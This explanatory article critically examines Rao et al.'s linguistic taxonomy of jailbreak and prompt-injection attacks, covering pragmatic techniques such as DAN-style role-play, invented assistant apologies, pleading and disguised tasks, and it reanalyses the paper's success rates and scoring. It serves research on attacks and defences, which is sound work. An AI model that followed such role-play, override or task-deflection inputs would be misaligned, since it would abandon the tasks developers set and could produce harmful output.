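# Pragmatic jailbreak techniques in Rao et al.'s linguistic taxonomy of attacks on language models

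## What the paper means by a jailbreak, and what pragmatics is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short unit, or "token," at a time. The companies that train these models sell access to other developers, who turn them into products by writing instructions in ordinary language, such as "translate the following text into Spanish" or "decide whether this post is hateful." The user's text goes after the instructions, and the model processes both as one text. In 2022, users began to show that they could type text that made a model ignore the developer's instructions and do something else, sometimes silly and sometimes offensive. They shared these tricks on Reddit and Twitter and called them "prompt injections" or "jailbreaks" more or less interchangeably.

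By 2023, many jailbreak tricks were known, but there was little order among them. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) proposed a classification based on linguistics. Abhinav Rao and Monojit Choudhury worked at Microsoft's research and development arm in India, Sachin Vashistha and Somak Aditya at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, and Atharva Naik at Carnegie Mellon University. The team thought the earlier studies were few and divergent, and wanted to avoid ad hoc lists in which each new combination of tricks could become a new category. They assumed an attacker who can only supply text, so they sorted attacks by the level of language the text exploits, from spelling through words, grammar and literal meaning up to meaning in context, which is the pragmatic level. Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2024) published the final version of the scheme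 at LREC-COLING, a computational linguistics conference held in Turin.

### The formal setting

The paper distinguishes between the organisation that makes the model, the developers who build an application on it, and the end users. It calls the first two "prompters" because both can contribute to the developer prompt, the instructions that come before anything the user types. Several developers may work on this prompt in turn, each changing the previous version. The paper therefore writes the final prompt, p, as a chain of functions that applies each developer's changes in order, starting from the organisation's opening text.

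Now let M be the model, T the task that the application should perform, and x the user's input. The model receives p and x joined end to end, and if all goes well it returns the aligned output

y = M(p.x)

where the dot stands for joining the two pieces of text. "Aligned" is a modest word here. It means that the output follows the intent of the prompters, whatever that intent happens to be. A jailbreak is a malicious input, x_m, which an attacker supplies in order to break that alignment, so that M(p.x_m) belongs to some other task T′. The new task need not be harmful, or even clearly defined.

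The paper illustrates its definition with a harmless attack. A developer has told a model to translate English sentences into Spanish, and a user types an English sentence asking for the translation of "Hello" into Hindi. The model should translate this sentence like any other, producing a Spanish sentence that asks for "Hello" in Hindi. If it answers in Hindi instead, it has treated the sentence as an order and the attack has worked, even if the Hindi is wrong. This counts as a jailbreak even though many users would find the Hindi answer helpful, because the definition depends only on what the developer asked for.

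The malicious text can also come from a hidden third party who alters an ordinary user's text on its way to the model. The paper calls this a man-in-the-middle attack. Rao and colleagues imitated it in some trials by placing a base input (harmless text, such as a sentence to translate) before the attack.

The weak point in M(p.x) is the dot, which joins the prompt and the input into a single sequence of tokens. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks where the developer's authority stops. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. In SQL injection, an older attack, a visitor to a website types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by passing in the visitor's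 text in a way that stops the database from ever running it as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, and David C thinks they may never have one.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

Rao and colleagues use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" for the same phenomenon, as many people did in 2023. Later writers have distinguished the two. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argued in March 2024 in his blog series *Prompt injection* that the difference matters. Prompt injection is an attack on an application that depends on joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted instructions. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model itself.

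Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of injection attacks, make much the same distinction and add that the two categories overlap without either containing the other. Making a translation tool write computer code is purely an injection because it breaks only the application's rules. Their example of a pure jailbreak is the "grandma" exploit, in which the user asks for forbidden information as though it were a fondly remembered bedtime story, when it is sent to a model with no developer prompt and so no instructions to override. The overlap is large in practice. As Willison points out, many chat products put some of their safety rules in the developer prompt, so overriding the prompt also gets an attacker past those rules.

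Under the later definitions, the Hindi translation is a mild prompt injection, not a jailbreak. The 2023 definition covers both kinds of attack, along with any other deliberate departure from the developer's task.

A reader who applies the later meaning to the paper's success rates will therefore misread them. In a test of safety training, a researcher asks a model for something it should decline to provide, and the attack fails if the model declines. If the Spanish translator is given the same request, the aligned output is a Spanish translation of it. A reply in English saying that it cannot help counts as misalignment, because the model has left its task. An incomplete or incorrect translation can also count, at least in part. This doesn't make the definition a bad one, since a developer whose translator has stopped translating does have a problem, but attacks can have a high success rate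 under it while producing very little dangerous output.

### Technique, intent and outcome

Rao and colleagues classify attacks on two separate axes, technique (how the attack is built) and intent (what the attacker wants from it). They took this arrangement from earlier work on database attacks. For example, ordering the model to forget all previous instructions is a technique. An attacker can use it to get insults, to extract the developer prompt, or to stop the model from answering at all. An attacker who wants insults could also use a disguised spelling or an invented story. "Pragmatic" describes an attack's technique, so the label doesn't indicate how harmful the attack is.

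The published paper has three intents:

- **Information leakage.** The attacker wants text that the application ought to keep to itself, such as the developer prompt or private data.
- **Misaligned content generation.** The attacker wants output that the prompters would not allow, such as hateful or offensive text.
- **Performance degradation.** The attacker wants the application to do its job badly, or to stop doing it.

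A single input can have more than one intent and combine several techniques. Performance degradation takes almost no extra effort when an attack achieves one of the other intents, because a model doing the attacker's task is usually not doing the developer's. Rao and colleagues remark on how easy it is to achieve.

An attack can have three outcomes. The model may carry on with the developer's task. It may abandon that task without doing what the attacker wanted, for instance by producing gibberish when the attacker was after the developer prompt. Or it may abandon the task and do what the attacker wanted. Some outputs are harder to classify. The paper's annotators found cases in which a model did part of a translation task and then obeyed the attacker, and they did not always agree on how to label them.

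The paper has a separate test for each of the two things that can go wrong. A property test checks whether the output still performs the developer's task. For translation, the simplest version uses a language identifier to check that the output is in the right language. An intent test checks whether the output does what the attacker wanted. Only the intent test can distinguish a model that merely fails at its task from one that obeys the attacker, and the rates of the two can differ widely. Human annotators judged a sample of outputs from four models and found that OPT, an openly released model with 175 billion parameters, had left its task in 58% of cases, the highest figure of the four, but had satisfied the attacker's intent in 11%, the lowest. OPT was therefore the most vulnerable of the four if success means disrupting the task, and the least vulnerable if it means achieving the attacker's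 intent. This is probably because OPT had no special training in following instructions, so it strayed from its task easily and was also bad at doing what attackers told it to do.

### Pragmatics

Pragmatics is the study of what people mean, and what they do, when they use words on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) contrasts it with semantics, which deals with the meanings that expressions have regardless of who uses them or when. One of the encyclopedia's examples is "I'll be there to pick you up at six." The sentence's spelling, words, grammar and literal meaning (that the speaker will come at six to collect the listener) don't show whether the speaker has made a promise or only mentioned a plan. If a police officer said the same words to a suspect, they might be a warning.

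The British philosopher J. L. Austin built a theory on this observation, which his student John Searle developed further. Austin distinguished three acts involved in speaking: saying something with a certain meaning (the locutionary act), doing something in saying it, such as promising, ordering or warning (the illocutionary act), and affecting the listener, such as by reassuring or alarming them (the perlocutionary act). "Speech act" usually refers to the second. Searle worked out rules for when a speech act succeeds. To promise, a speaker has to talk about a future action of their own that the listener wants and that is not obviously going to happen anyway. The speaker must also intend to do it, and the words must count as taking on an obligation. Most of these conditions concern the people and the situation, so a closer reading of the sentence will not show whether they hold.

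Searle classed orders and requests as directives, which are attempts to get the listener to do something. In the Hindi example, the user's sentence has the form of a directive, but a translation tool should translate it rather than follow it. In a broad sense, nearly every jailbreak depends on a mistake about speech acts, because the model follows text as a command when it should have treated it as material to work on. Rao and colleagues use "pragmatic" more narrowly, for attacks that rely on what the text implies beyond its literal meaning or on the situation it sets up.

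The other background concept is implicature, the philosopher H. P. Grice's term for what a speaker means without literally saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." She has told him that she isn't going, though no part of her sentence means that. Alan infers this from what he asked, his assumption that she is answering him, and his knowledge that going to a party is not work. If he had asked what she was doing today, the same reply would have implied only that she was going to work. Barb can also add that she might be able to leave early, which takes back the implication without contradicting what she said.

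Grice explained such inferences with a Cooperative Principle, under which people in a conversation expect one another to contribute what its purpose requires. He spelled this out in maxims requiring speakers to give enough information but not too much, and to be truthful, relevant and clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners look for an interpretation in which the speaker is still cooperating. In one of Grice's examples, a man has just started work in a bank, and a friend reports that he is getting on well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. Taken literally, the remark about prison is true but irrelevant. The listener assumes that it must be relevant somehow, and concludes that the friend thinks the man might be tempted to steal.

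Two features of implicature carry over to attacks on language models. First, the message is implied rather than stated. A filter that scanned the friend's remark for an accusation of dishonesty would find none, and a filter that scans a user's input for forbidden requests will likewise miss a request that is only implied. Second, listeners assume the speaker is cooperating, and a speaker can abuse that assumption. If Barb knew she was going to the party, her answer misled Alan, although every word of it may have been true.

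Rao and colleagues do not believe that models are capable of cognition, though talk of inference and cooperation might suggest it. They say so in a footnote to "cognitive hacking", one of their pragmatic sub-types, in which the attacker invents a situation that seems to warrant the unwanted answer. They chose the name by analogy, because a human reader would need imagination to go along with such a text.

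## How the taxonomy separates pragmatic techniques from the other classes

Rao and colleagues named their five classes of technique after levels of language, but they use the linguistic terms by analogy, as with "cognitive hacking." The classes describe the text an attacker writes, not stages of processing inside a model.

### The five classes

An attack's class depends on which level of language the attacker manipulates to divert the model from the developer's task. An orthographic technique changes the script, spelling or encoding of the text. A lexical technique relies on particular words or phrases. A morpho-syntactic technique uses grammatical form (the structure of words and sentences), typically by leaving something unfinished. A semantic technique works through literal meaning, openly telling or showing the model what to do instead. A pragmatic technique works through meaning in context: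 the situation the text sets up, the need the user seems to have, or the kind of task the request appears to be.

These definitions also imply what a filter would have to recognise in order to catch each class.

| Class | What the attacker manipulates | Sub-types | What a filter would have to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthographic (ORTH) | Script, spelling or encoding | None named separately; examples are Base64 and leetspeak | How to turn the text back into ordinary writing |
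| Lexical | The choice of particular words or phrases | None among the tested attacks | Which words and phrases shift the output |
| Morpho-syntactic | Grammatical form and completeness | Text completion as instruction (TCINS) | That the text is unfinished, and what would finish it |
| Semantic | Literal content | Direct instruction (INSTR), few-shot hacking (FSH) | What the text tells or shows the model to do |
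| Pragmatic | Situation, apparent need, apparent task | Cognitive hacking (COG), instruction repetition (IR), indirect task deflection (ITD) | What the text would get the model to do in this application, whatever it appears to be |

The rows follow the order of the linguistic levels, not their difficulty. A simple word filter could catch a user who always pleads in the same polite phrases, while an unusual encoding could get past a much more sophisticated filter. The lexical class has less support than the others because none of the 55 attacks that Rao and colleagues wrote for their experiments is labeled lexical. It rests on the theory and on examples from other researchers.

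Suppose again that a developer has asked for Spanish translations and a user has the harmless goal of getting Hindi instead. With an orthographic technique, the user would encode the request for Hindi in a form the model can decode. A lexical technique would fill the input with words that make Hindi output more likely, without asking for it. A morpho-syntactic technique would end the input partway through a Hindi sentence for the model to continue. With a semantic technique, the user could order the model to use Hindi or supply several English sentences paired with Hindi translations.

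The pragmatic options are more varied. The user could describe a Hindi lesson in which the model is the teacher (COG), repeatedly ask for Hindi and explain how much it would help (IR), or ask for help with another task that requires a Hindi translation, such as filling in a bilingual menu (ITD). The goal and the damage to the developer's application are the same in every case.

### Cognitive hacking

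Cognitive hacking puts the model in an invented situation, or gives it a persona, in which the unwanted answer seems warranted. This definition includes role-play, which is not a separate sub-type. The technique relies on language models fitting their output to the setting described in the text, which is one of the things that makes them useful. A model given the opening of a courtroom drama will produce lines suited to a courtroom. If the setting contains a character who breaks every rule, a rule-breaking line fits that setting.

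The attacks printed in the paper show two different ways of doing this. For the code-generation task, the attacker writes a long introduction to a fictional uncensored AI, with a history, a set of policies and a sample of its rude replies. The attacker also tells the model that the user consents to the content and has educational purposes. For the summarisation task, the attack is only a couple of sentences long and contains no fictional character. Instead, the attacker invents an earlier part of the conversation, writing in the assistant's voice as if it had already apologised for being unable to summarise the article and announced that it would lengthen it instead.

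The best-known example of the period was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now," which circulated on Reddit. Rao and colleagues describe it as a combination of instructions and cognitive hacking. The user sets up a fictional scenario with a list of rules and punishments for failing to comply. The prompt also lets the model give a "safe" answer next to the "unlocked" one, so it can give its usual reply without leaving the fiction.

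Rao and colleagues consider cognitive hacking the most common type of jailbreak in actual use. In March 2023 they collected 56,409 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum and 9,815 from its OpenAI forum, and counted how often five terms appeared. Much of the discussion was about DAN. The counts are good evidence that DAN was famous, but they can't show what share of actual attacks used the technique, since people also post about a jailbreak to complain that it has stopped working.

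The term "cognitive hacking" is older than language models and originally referred to deceiving people. Rao and colleagues took it from *Cognitive hacking*, a 2002 article by Cybenko, Giani and Thompson that uses a hoax about Emulex, a server and storage company, to illustrate what networked information can do. On 25 August 2000, a hacker's fake press release announced that Emulex was revising its earnings from a gain to a loss, and its shares plummeted within minutes. A book chapter by the same researchers, also titled *Cognitive Hacking*, defines the term as an attack on a computer or information system that has to change human users' perceptions and behaviour to succeed. Their *Cognitive Hacking and the Value of Information* contrasts such attacks with "autonomous" ones, which take place entirely inside computers and networks.

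Under the original definition, most jailbreaks would not be cognitive hacking, because an attacker who gets a chatbot to play a villain has not changed any human's beliefs. Rao and colleagues kept the idea of giving the target a false picture of the situation, but made the target the model instead of a person. Their footnote denying that models are capable of cognition matters because the term "cognitive hacking" would otherwise suggest that the model has perceptions for the attacker to change.

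The older field of computer security didn't oppose "cognitive" to "semantic" either, and used the two words for much the same attacks. Thompson and Guillory (2025), in *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches*, trace the idea of a semantic attack to Martin Libicki, who in 1994 divided attacks on computer networks into physical, syntactic and semantic ones. A semantic attack in Libicki's sense leaves the system running and manipulates the decisions that a person, an organisation or a software agent makes with it. The Dartmouth group worked on such attacks from 2001 to 2003 in its Semantic Hacking Project, and introduced the word "cognitive" to stress that human interpretation was at risk. The published taxonomy's distinction between semantic and pragmatic attacks comes from linguistics.

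### Instruction repetition and indirect task deflection

In instruction repetition, the attacker repeats a request or pleads with the model. The printed examples involve more pleading than repetition. In one, aimed at a hate-speech classifier, the user acknowledges that the model can give a wrong label, says they really need it to, asks politely, and adds that it would be helpful.

A reader can tell exactly what the user wants from the literal meaning of this request. The pragmatic part is the pressure. People often take insistence as a sign that something matters to the speaker, and they sometimes give in because of it. In Austin's terms, the attacker hopes that adding urgency, without changing the content of the request, will have a perlocutionary effect, a change in what the listener does. If this works on a model, a plausible reason is that people wrote its training text, in which pleas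 often precede compliance, and that developers then trained it to be helpful. Rao and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on that explanation, or on the model having any sympathy for the user.

In indirect task deflection, the attacker presents a malicious task as a different one that the application might accept. A model may decline to explain how to do something harmful but write a program or a story that contains the same explanation, if its safeguards cover the task only in its usual form. This technique has the closest parallel with Grice's implicature, because what the user wants differs from what the request seems to be about.

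Not all of the printed examples fit this description. In one summarisation example that does, the attacker asks for a "summary" that adds information and is longer than the original, which keeps the name of the developer's task but reverses its substance. One code generation example is a one-line request for code about hotwiring a car. Its only disguise is the form of a coding task, and the harmful subject is stated openly. One translation example is even less disguised, because the attacker tells the model not to translate and then adds an insult. By the definitions above, that looks more like direct instruction. The idea of a disguised task is clear enough, but a reader who tried to learn the category from the examples would have trouble separating it from the semantic class.

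The sub-types also differ in what makes them pragmatic. Instruction repetition leaves the goal visible and adds pressure, while indirect task deflection tries to hide the goal. Cognitive hacking can do either, or can make the answer seem appropriate. They all depend on context, but there is no obvious reason why a model that resists one should resist the others. Later taxonomies have split the class.

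### Few-shot hacking, text completion and the change of labels

The published paper places few-shot hacking and text completion as instruction outside the pragmatic class, although lists of pragmatic techniques often include them. Few-shot prompting means showing a model a few worked examples before giving it a new case. In few-shot hacking, the attacker supplies misleading examples, such as insults labelled as harmless and friendly remarks labelled as hateful. The content of the examples defines a new task, which is presumably why the paper counts the technique as semantic. There is also a fair argument for calling it pragmatic, because the examples never state that the rule has changed and the model has to infer the new one, so the instruction is in a sense implied.

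Text completion as instruction exploits the fact that language models continue text. The attacker stops in the middle of a sentence, a list or a line of dialogue, where the most likely continuation is the unwanted output. Rao and colleagues classify this as morpho-syntactic because the incomplete form prompts the model to produce that output. Their examples again contain more than the definition requires. One first asks the model to consider an imaginary conversation between a bot and a user, which is a minor use of cognitive hacking, and then breaks off after the number of the next item in a list of possible replies.

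Some of the confusion comes from revisions to the paper. The first version, posted in May 2023, had no pragmatic class. It classed cognitive hacking, instruction repetition, indirect task deflection, few-shot hacking and direct instruction as "semantic," and text completion as instruction as "syntactic." Rao and colleagues introduced the five classes in a February 2024 revision and kept them in the version published that May. Some of the later tables still label orthographic attacks "SYN," a label left over from the old scheme.

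"Semantic" attacks include role-play in the 2023 version of the paper but not in the 2024 version, so anyone who cites the paper for a claim about them has to give the version. Several of the attacks stayed the same. For example, the pleading message to the hate-speech classifier has the same wording in both versions. Its class changed because Rao and colleagues divided the field differently, not because they had discovered something new about how the attack works.

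### Attacks with more than one label

One input can have several technique labels, and the paper's main illustration has three. The attacker first orders the model to forget its earlier instructions, which is direct instruction, a semantic technique. The attacker then tells the model to imagine being a murderer, which is cognitive hacking, a pragmatic technique. The text ends partway through the murderer's next remark for the model to complete, which is text completion as instruction, a morpho-syntactic technique. The attack also has two intents, misaligned content generation and performance degradation.

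Rao and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a short list of basic types can describe a large number of attacks.

They tried the scheme out on attacks that other researchers had collected. The largest set came from *Jailbroken*, a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, and it ended up spread over all five classes:

- **Orthographic:** Base64 and its variants, ROT13 (a simple letter-substitution cipher), leetspeak, the removal of vowels, automated obfuscation and the splitting of a request into pieces. Poems, style injection and an attack named "Combination-1" are here too.
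- **Lexical:** distractors, which surround the real request with irrelevant ones.
- **Morpho-syntactic:** prefix injection, which gets the model to begin its answer with agreeable words.
- **Semantic:** few-shot examples in a data format, and refusal suppression, which forbids the usual phrases for declining.
- **Pragmatic:** several personas (including AIM, "evil confidant" and a supposed developer mode), a villainous system prompt, a request for a Wikipedia article and other combined attacks. Poems and style injection appear here for the second time.

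Most of these placements make sense, and the personas fit the pragmatic class particularly well. The placement of the distractors is harder to justify. An attacker who hides one request among others changes the structure of the conversation, and the attack doesn't obviously depend on any particular word or phrase.

The other two collections are spread less evenly across the classes. Xinyue Shen and colleagues had gathered variants of DAN under names such as "Toxic," "Opposite," "Anarchy" and "Virtualization," and Rao and colleagues would classify all of them as pragmatic. Maximilian Mozes and colleagues had proposed three broad types of attack by analogy with computer security. Their "obfuscation" is mostly orthographic in Rao et al.'s taxonomy, their "code injection" is mostly semantic but can be pragmatic, and their "virtualization," in which the attacker builds an imaginary world, is mostly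 cognitive hacking. The pragmatic class clearly brings together attacks that other people had filed under many different names, but it distinguishes them less well, because nearly everything in the DAN family falls under the single sub-type of cognitive hacking.

### How well the boundaries hold

Rao and colleagues believe their five classes are exhaustive for attackers who have no access to the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, because they derived the classes from first principles. They don't extend the claim to the sub-types, which they based on the jailbreaks people were using at the time.

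The claim is plausible but rather easy to satisfy, because any piece of writing has spelling, words, some form, a meaning and a context, so any written attack will fit somewhere. The closest thing to a counterexample is the adversarial suffix, a string of near-gibberish found by computer search that an attacker adds to a request. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that suffixes computed on openly available models could also work on commercial models whose parameters were secret. Such a string has almost no grammar or message. It can still go into the lexical class if any sequence of characters counts as a word or phrase, but then the class has little to do with vocabulary as linguists understand it.

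Exhaustive classes can also overlap, and the semantic class is the hardest to separate from the others because nearly every attack depends on the meaning of its text. An encoded order works only if the model decodes it and acts on its meaning, and the encoded attacks in the paper also include a plain English instruction to ignore the previous task and follow the decoded text. Cognitive hacking also contains literal instructions about the role to play. If any reliance on meaning made an attack semantic, the label would apply to almost everything. Classifying an attack therefore requires deciding which level matters most, and the definitions give no procedure for this.

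A researcher could test which technique makes an attack work by removing the technique and keeping the request. For an encoded attack, this would mean sending the same order in plain text. If the model follows only the encoded version, the encoding is what makes the attack work. For a role-play, it would mean removing the character. The attacks in the paper don't come in such matched pairs. Its human annotators judged the models' outputs rather than the techniques, so there is no figure for how often two people would give the same attack the same label.

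The taxonomy places poems and style injection in two classes each, and either label is defensible. Asking for verse, or for an answer that follows unusual style rules, affects the surface of the text, though in the model's reply rather than the attacker's input. It also changes the context, since people expect different things from a poem than from a technical manual.

Rao and colleagues' scheme permits multiple labels, which answers the charge of inconsistency. An attack can be both orthographic and pragmatic, just as a sentence can be both misspelled and sarcastic. But permitting multiple labels doesn't settle when each one applies. A generous labeler will mark almost every attack as semantic, while a stricter one will mark only the plain orders, and both can claim to be following the scheme.

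The paper doesn't apply multiple labels consistently. "Combination-1" in *Jailbroken* mixes prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64. Rao and colleagues classify these ingredients as morpho-syntactic, semantic and orthographic, so the combination should have all three labels, but they list it only as orthographic. Their tables of test attacks also give each text a single type, even the encoded orders with plain instructions attached and the unfinished list set in an imaginary conversation. The success rate for a type therefore covers the texts in which the researchers judged that type to be the main ingredient.

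## What the original experiments measured

Rao and colleagues tried their attacks on nine language models. Six came from OpenAI: the small text-ada, text-babbage and text-curie, the larger text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, and the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo. The other three were openly released: BLOOM and OPT, with about 175 billion parameters each, and FLAN-T5-XXL, with 11 billion. Newer models have since replaced all nine, and the success rates describe those models at that time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes real progress in making models resist jailbreaks and attributes it more to effort and investment than to models getting smarter. The speaker's team had still broken every model it tried.

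### The attacks and the prompts

The team wrote 55 jailbreaks by hand, drawing on Twitter, videos and earlier research on toxic text. The jailbreaks covered translation, hate-speech classification, summarisation and code generation. Each had one of three goals: to make the model do something other than its task ("goal hijack"), to read the developer prompt ("prompt leakage") or to make the model stop answering ("denial of service").

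For each task the team also gathered 100 base inputs. Most came from existing datasets, but for code generation they had another OpenAI model write the requests. They ran some jailbreaks with more than one base input, which brought the total to about 3,700 prompts, and they sent the whole set to every model.

Rao and colleagues used the same attacks on every model because they reasoned that an attacker usually knows what an application does but not which model it runs on. Microsoft, for example, didn't confirm that its Bing chatbot used GPT-4 until five weeks after people could first try it. Using the same attacks makes the models easier to compare, but real attackers reword failed attacks and try again, which the experiment left out. It measured how often a fixed English text works on the first attempt, and a persistent attacker would presumably succeed more often.

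### Four ways of scoring an output

Rao et al. used two automated tests to check whether a model had departed from its task and one to check whether it had done what the attacker wanted. Human annotators also judged both.

The programmatic property test took the least effort, requiring only a few lines of code for each task. The code checks that a translation is in the target language, that a classification is one of the two permitted labels, that a summary has fewer words than the original, and that a program's syntax is correct.

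The tests, which Rao and colleagues call rudimentary, miss some obvious failures. A two-word insult passes as a summary of a long article because it is shorter than the article. An empty response also passes, even though that is the goal of a denial-of-service attack. A program for stealing cars passes the test for code as long as it works.

This limitation matters most for the pragmatic techniques. Indirect task deflection often keeps the outward form of the developer's task, which is all the test checks. The problem is worse for instruction repetition. Both instruction repetition attacks in the experiment plead with a hate-speech classifier to give wrong labels. Wrong labels are still permitted labels, so the model would pass the property test even if the attacks had worked every time.

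As a second measure of the same thing, the team asked GPT-4 to judge whether the model had kept to its task. They gave GPT-4 the developer prompt, the user's input, the model's output and a few worked examples. In one of the translation examples, the user's text tells the model to translate a different phrase into French, and the model does so. This output is labeled as an accurate translation but a departure from the task, a distinction that a language identifier could not make.

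The malicious action test automatically checked whether the attacker got what they wanted. The team applied it to around 2,400 prompts. For prompt leakage, the test counted an attack as successful if the output had a five-word overlap with the developer prompt.

Finally, three graduate students in computer science, all trained in language processing, labelled 800 outputs from four of the models. Two of them labelled each output independently, and the third settled any disagreement. They decided whether the model had left its task fully, partly or not at all, and whether the output satisfied the attacker's intent. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

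### Results by technique

The malicious action test gives the clearest figures for separate techniques. These are its results for gpt-3.5-turbo:

| Technique | Class | Attacks that achieved their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hacking (COG) | Pragmatic | 99.50% |
| Direct instruction (INSTR) | Semantic | 56.94% |
| Few-shot hacking (FSH) | Semantic | 50.25% |
| Text completion as instruction (TCINS) | Morpho-syntactic | 49.88% |
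| Orthographic (ORTH) | Orthographic | 33.44% |
| Indirect task deflection (ITD) | Pragmatic | 0.50% |

Rao and colleagues left out instruction repetition because they had too few examples of it, and purely lexical attacks because they wrote none.

The pragmatic class has both the best result and the worst, so their average of 50% describes neither. Although cognitive hacking and indirect task deflection both use context, they weren't equally effective in these experiments.

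Cognitive hacking succeeded in 40% to 55% of cases on the other models, so the near-perfect score is particular to gpt-3.5-turbo. The wording of the attacks may partly explain this. The three printed cognitive hacking attacks for summarisation all start with the same sham apology in the assistant's voice, and a model trained on conversations may be especially likely to stick to a position it appears to have just taken. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment included no version of these attacks without the apology.

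Indirect task deflection never had a success rate above 14.85% on any model, probably in part because of flaws in the attacks. One attack, labelled as prompt leakage, asks the model to write and run a program that makes it speak Spanish, which a model could do without revealing any of the developer prompt. Another asks the model to run code that closes the application it is in, which a model that only produces text cannot do. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that these models could detect a well-disguised request.

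When GPT-4 was the judge, cognitive hacking again came first, but orthographic attacks came second. In gpt-3.5-turbo's malicious action results, orthographic attacks are second from last. The two measures test for different things, so their results should differ on encoded text. A model that can't decode the text may produce nonsense, which departs from its task without doing anything the attacker asked for.

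The GPT-4 results also suggested that attacks worked less often as models got larger, up to text-davinci-002, and then more often again on gpt-3.5-turbo and code-davinci-002. Rao and colleagues attributed the reversal to further training in following instructions or doing particular tasks. This is plausible, since a model that is better at obeying the developer may also be better at obeying an attacker. But the models differed in many other ways, and nobody compared the same model with and without the extra instruction training.

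The first version of the paper, from May 2023, reported an earlier run with 49 attack prompts. Cognitive hacking was again the most successful technique, and instruction repetition never succeeded. The two versions share many of their attacks, so their agreement on cognitive hacking is weaker evidence than it appears. The property test would have recorded no successes for instruction repetition whether or not the pleading had any effect.

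### How many attacks a percentage stands for

The published rates for cognitive hacking fit a total of 201 prompts, which would make gpt-3.5-turbo's 99.50% result 200 successes out of 201. (This count and the ones that follow are calculations from the published percentages.) The team produced thousands of prompts by reusing some attacks with different base inputs. Each task had 100 base inputs, so a total of 201 suggests only about two attack texts, each used 100 times, plus one prompt on its own.

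The base inputs vary the harmless text around an attack, which helps to show whether the attack works on one article but not another. They don't show whether another invented situation would work as well, so for judging cognitive hacking in general, the sample size is closer to two than to 201.

The same arithmetic makes the middling scores ambiguous. Few-shot hacking's 50.25% fits 101 successes out of 201. It could mean that two attacks each worked about half the time, or that one worked on every base input and the other on none. In the second case, "few-shot hacking works half the time" would be misleading, since success would depend almost entirely on which text the attacker picked. Cognitive hacking's 40% to 55% on the other models has the same ambiguity. Orthographic attacks, at 33.44%, fit 204 successes out of 610, or roughly two attacks out of six.

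The ranking could still be right. The experiments showed that two cognitive hacking texts worked on gpt-3.5-turbo almost every time, but ranking whole techniques would require many different attacks of each kind, ideally written by different people.

### Where the yardsticks disagree

The human labels are much less alarming than the automated ones:

| Model | Left its task | Satisfied the attacker's intent |
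|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 27% | 13% |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 34% | 20% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 34% | 18% |
| OPT | 58% | 11% |

For gpt-3.5-turbo, the six rates from the malicious action test average about 48%, but the annotators found that attackers got what they wanted 18% of the time. The figures come from different sets of outputs, so they may differ somewhat, but a gap of 30 points is hard to explain by sampling.

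According to the malicious action test, 99.56% of prompt leakage attacks on OPT succeeded, although the annotators judged that attacks of all kinds on OPT met their intent only 11% of the time. The five-word rule probably caused this discrepancy. Models without instruction training, such as OPT, tend to continue whatever pattern they are given. If a developer prompt contains several examples that begin with the same line, a model that adds another example will repeat that line and trigger the test. The words have technically leaked, but nobody reading the output would think that the attacker had extracted the prompt.

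The two tests of whether a model had kept to its task also disagreed. GPT-4 and the programmatic property test gave the same verdict on 20,603 of 33,705 outputs, or 61%. Given how often each test gave each verdict in the published table, they would have agreed on about 51% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore about 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the human annotators. Rao and colleagues call the agreement poor and take it as a sign that detecting jailbreaks is hard.

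Even the human figures are not fully consistent. Another table in the paper implies that the annotators considered the attacker's intent satisfied in about half of the cases, not in 11% to 20%. This may be because that table leaves out outputs where the model stayed on task, since the question of intent didn't arise for them. Dividing the second column above by the first gives close to half for code-davinci-002 (48%), FLAN-T5-XXL (59%) and gpt-3.5-turbo (53%), but only 19% for OPT. The explanation might therefore account for most of the discrepancy, but not clearly all of it.

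The lower figures are probably the better guide to how often attackers succeeded, since they come from people who read the outputs and applied the stricter standard. The main human results are broken down by model, not technique, so the ranking of techniques is based on the automated tests.

### The correction for GPT-4's mistakes

Rao and colleagues tried to get around this by using the human labels to correct GPT-4's counts for each technique. Suppose GPT-4 puts p outputs in one category, such as "successful attack," and q outputs in the other. The corrected number of successful attacks is then

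p′ = p × TPR + q × FNR

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that GPT-4 identifies, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share it misses, so the two add up to 1.

The aim is sensible, but the formula doesn't achieve it. Imagine that 10 out of 100 attacks really succeeded and that GPT-4 recognised 7 of them, missed 3 and raised no false alarms. The true-positive rate is 0.7 and the false-negative rate 0.3. GPT-4 has labelled 7 attacks as successes and 93 as failures, so the formula gives

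p′ = 7 × 0.7 + 93 × 0.3 = 32.8

The right answer was 10. GPT-4's uncorrected count of 7 was much closer.

The second term misapplies the false-negative rate, which is the share of real successes that GPT-4 labelled as failures, or 3 out of 10 in this example. The formula applies that 30% to all 93 outputs that GPT-4 labelled as failures. A proper correction would instead use the fraction of those outputs that the annotators judged to be successes, which is 3 out of 93.

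At the other end of the scale the error goes the opposite way. If 90 of the 100 attacks had succeeded and GPT-4 had recognised 63 of them, the formula would give 63 × 0.7 + 37 × 0.3, or about 55. In general it pulls every rate toward 50%, and the less accurate GPT-4 is at recognising successes (down to a true-positive rate of one half), the harder it pulls. In symbols, if r is the original rate and r′ the corrected one,

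r′ − 0.5 = (2 × TPR − 1) × (r − 0.5)

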